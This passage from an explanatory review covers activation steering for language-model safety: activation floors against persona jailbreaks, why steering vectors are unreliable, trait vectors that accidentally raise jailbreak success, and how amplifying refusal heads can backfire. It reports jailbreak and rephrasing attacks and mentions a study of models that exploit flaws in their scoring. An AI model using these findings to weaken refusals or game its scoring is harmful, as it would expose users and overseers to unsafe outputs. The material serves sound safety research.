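With τ = 6, a position of 8 stays at 8 and a position of 2 becomes 6, so the method sets a floor despite its name. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which steers models that exploit flaws in how their work is scored, distinguishes floors from true caps. A true cap, p' = min(p, τ), only removes an excess. If p is 10 and τ is 6, it has the same effect as a gain of 0.6. A floor can also supply a signal when p is 0, which no gain can do. The researchers used floors to make a model refer to its written guidelines while reasoning, because it otherwise didn't mention them.

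Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of the positions in their role-playing data, which they report is close to the assistant's average. If so, the floor also raises many ordinary activations, though mostly by small amounts. Capping one layer had little effect, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. They tested 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to play a harmful character. These jailbreaks succeed 65% to 89% of the time on unprotected models.

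The best settings reduced harmful responses to jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. At that rate, a model that gave harmful responses to 80% of the jailbreaks would still do so for about a third of them. The researchers chose these settings from many combinations of layers and limits by looking at the same jailbreaks and abilities, so the results may somewhat overstate the method's effectiveness. Steering can also weaken abilities that the four benchmarks don't cover. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, this could happen even when steering stayed within a strict limit on benchmark losses.

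The researchers also steered the model toward the assistant by adding a vector, and this substantially reduced harmful responses too. But they added the vector at one middle layer and applied the floor at a range of later layers, so the two experiments can't show that a floor is better than an added vector.

The limit may also need adjusting for each language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that limits calibrated on English don't transfer to other languages. If a model's normal position in another language lies below the English limit, capping will change its activations even when nothing is wrong. Llama's honesty threshold similarly misclassified ordinary questions as dishonest.

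### Why a steering vector works on some prompts and fails on others

The scores so far are averages, and a vector that works on average can still have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts. Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studies the causes by testing Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behavior and personality.

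Each vector is the average of the differences between paired examples, and vectors worked more reliably when those differences pointed in similar directions. Suppose three pairs give differences of (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average, (2, 0), is close to all three. Differences of (6, 0), (3, 1) and (−3, −1) have the same average, but the third points in roughly the opposite direction, so adding the average to that example moves its activation away from the behavior.

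Vectors were also more reliable when the examples with and without the behavior overlapped less along the steering direction. An engineer can use both patterns to predict from the training examples whether a vector is likely to work.

Braun also built vectors from seven types of prompt. They pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviors. So changing the wording of the examples probably won't help with a behavior that steers badly. Braun concludes from the correlations that some behaviors don't correspond to a straight line in activation space, so no single vector can represent them well. This is an interpretation, and the experiments didn't test scaling. If the interpretation is right, scaling activations along the same line should also be unreliable, because it would amplify a poor measure of the behavior.

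### Vectors that weaken refusal by accident

Even a vector that reliably has its intended effect can change other behavior. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for traits with no obvious connection to refusal, such as openness, agreeing with the user and self-awareness, on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Qwen 2.5 14B gave harmful answers 4% of the time without steering, 42% when steered toward self-awareness, and 80% when the researchers also added a simple jailbreak.

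The cosine similarity between a trait's vector and the refusal direction helped predict the vector's effect on safety. Vectors that pointed against refusal made jailbreaks more successful. For one type of jailbreak, similarity explained 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors in five models, but almost none in the smallest. The trait's meaning was a worse predictor. For instance, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made models safer.

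Tests of two vectors on harmless prompts suggest that much of this change in refusal is a shift in the model's threshold for refusing, because refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose or fell together. The self-awareness vector, which points against refusal, reduced false refusals, while a vector that points toward refusal increased them sharply.

The overlap with the refusal direction causes part of the effect. When Li and colleagues removed it from the vectors, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. The much stronger correlation may arise because vectors that oppose the measured refusal direction also oppose other directions involved in refusal. Li and colleagues also suggest that later layers may recreate the removed component.

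A follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), uses an optimization method to find the harmful part of the vector. The method searches for one direction whose removal from the vector makes refusal words as likely as possible on harmful prompts. The repaired vector must still have nearly the same effect on the intended trait and must not make refusal more likely on harmless prompts.

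The table shows average attack success for three traits (accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness) under seven test conditions:

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The repair also worked on three kinds of attack that the search hadn't used. On average, the repaired vectors had 88% to 113% of their original effect on the intended trait. On harmless prompts that sound harmful, false refusals stayed within about 3 percentage points of the unsteered rate.

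With the repaired vectors, attack success in both Qwen models fell below its level without steering. The vectors therefore strengthen refusal, which makes sense because the search rewards any increase in refusal words.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of a vector that harms safety can be separated from the useful part, but their tests show that this separation is easily lost. When they dropped both search conditions for one trait in Llama, they found a direction whose removal raised false refusals by 50 points and reversed the effect on the trait. In a Qwen model, removing two directions instead of one cut the intended effect by more than half.

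These studies used only added vectors, so they can't show that scaling is safer. A gain could cause the same problem, because doubling the output of a head that contributes to self-awareness would also double any small contribution it makes against refusal. Engineers could screen gains with the same kind of search, much as Wu and colleagues limited how far their neuron gains could change a model's output on general text.

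### When a gain amplifies the wrong thing

A gain's most basic limit is that it can't amplify a missing signal, which should matter most when an attacker disguises a request. Chu and colleagues tested an attack in which another language model rephrases the request until one version succeeds. Their edits raised the share of safe responses from 2% to 34% in Mistral, from 4% to 20% in Qwen 2.5 and from 0% to 6% in Guanaco. These increases were far smaller than those against the optimized strings.

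Rephrasing may have hidden the harm from the detection heads, but this is an inference, because the researchers measured the heads' signals on plain harmful requests and not on rephrased ones. Readable disguises don't always defeat the edits. Against another attack that also uses fluent text, the edits raised safe responses from 4% to 93% in Qwen 2.5.

Better evidence exists for the opposite problem, that a gain also amplifies false alarms. In three models, Chu and colleagues measured how strongly the detection and refusal heads write along the refusal direction at the end of different prompts:

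| Signal from the refusal heads | Llama 2 | Guanaco | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.235 | 0.425 | 0.976 |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.356 |
| Ordinary neutral requests | 0.148 | 0.140 | 0.259 |
| Math problems | 0.117 | 0.084 | −0.054 |

Doubling the output of these heads adds an amount equal to their original output, so an ordinary request receives 63% of the boost that a harmful one does in Llama 2, and 27% in Qwen 3. The detection heads are more selective in Llama 2, where their signal on neutral requests is 31% of their signal on harmful ones. For math problems in Qwen 3, the signal is negative, so doubling it pushes the model slightly away from refusal.

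These numbers show how scaling can cause false refusals, but they can't be used to predict how many there will be. Of the three models, Llama 2 has the least selective refusal heads, yet it is the only one in which false refusals fell. The signals at the end of a prompt are only an early step toward refusal, and later layers may process the amplified signals differently in each model.

The right gain is also hard to set. Chu and colleagues varied the gain on the detection and refusal heads together, leaving the neurons alone. Averaged over the six models, the results against strings optimized on the original models were:

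| Gain on both kinds of head | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| 1 (original model) | 42% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 4 | 5% |

At a gain of 4, the models were much less safe than the unedited models, though some of the "unsafe" responses may have been garbled text that the automatic judge misread. In a separate sample from the edited models, a human annotator judged 94% of the responses safe, while the automatic judge rated only 78% safe. High gains also reduced general ability. Raising only the detection heads' gain from 2 to 3 cut Qwen 3's MMLU score from 70.3% to 43.5%.

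Applying even a moderate gain to more components can make a model less safe. In Llama 3, scaling the safety neurons as well as the heads lowered the rate of safe responses to harmful requests without a jailbreak from 100% to 91%. Against one of the stronger attacks, the rate fell from 89% to 27%.

The problem of finding the right components within one model is partly solved. When Chu and colleagues repeated their search on random subsets of their prompt pairs, they mostly found the same refusal heads and safety neurons. Switching off the top 1% of the circuit's components cut Llama 3's rate of safe responses under attack from 75% to 2%, which shows that these components matter for refusal.

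A rule for selecting components may work in one model but not in another. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) looks for suppressed safety features by scoring how active they could become instead of how active they are. In Gemma 2 2B, the selected features tend to point toward refusal, but in Qwen 3 8B the highest-scoring ones point away from it, toward the direction associated with successful jailbreaks. An engineer who amplified only features that point toward refusal would therefore miss Qwen's highest-scoring features. Selecting features by their current activity could also miss them, and scaling a feature that stays suppressed would have little effect.

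Narrowing a change to a few heads doesn't guarantee fewer side effects either. When Izawa and colleagues added vectors to strengthen harmful personas, steering only the style heads kept perplexity lowest, but steering the whole residual stream sometimes did less damage to MMLU performance and instruction-following. They infer that harmful behavior depends on circuits that partly overlap with those for factual reasoning. If so, amplifying or suppressing these circuits could affect ordinary answers even when an engineer has found the right components.
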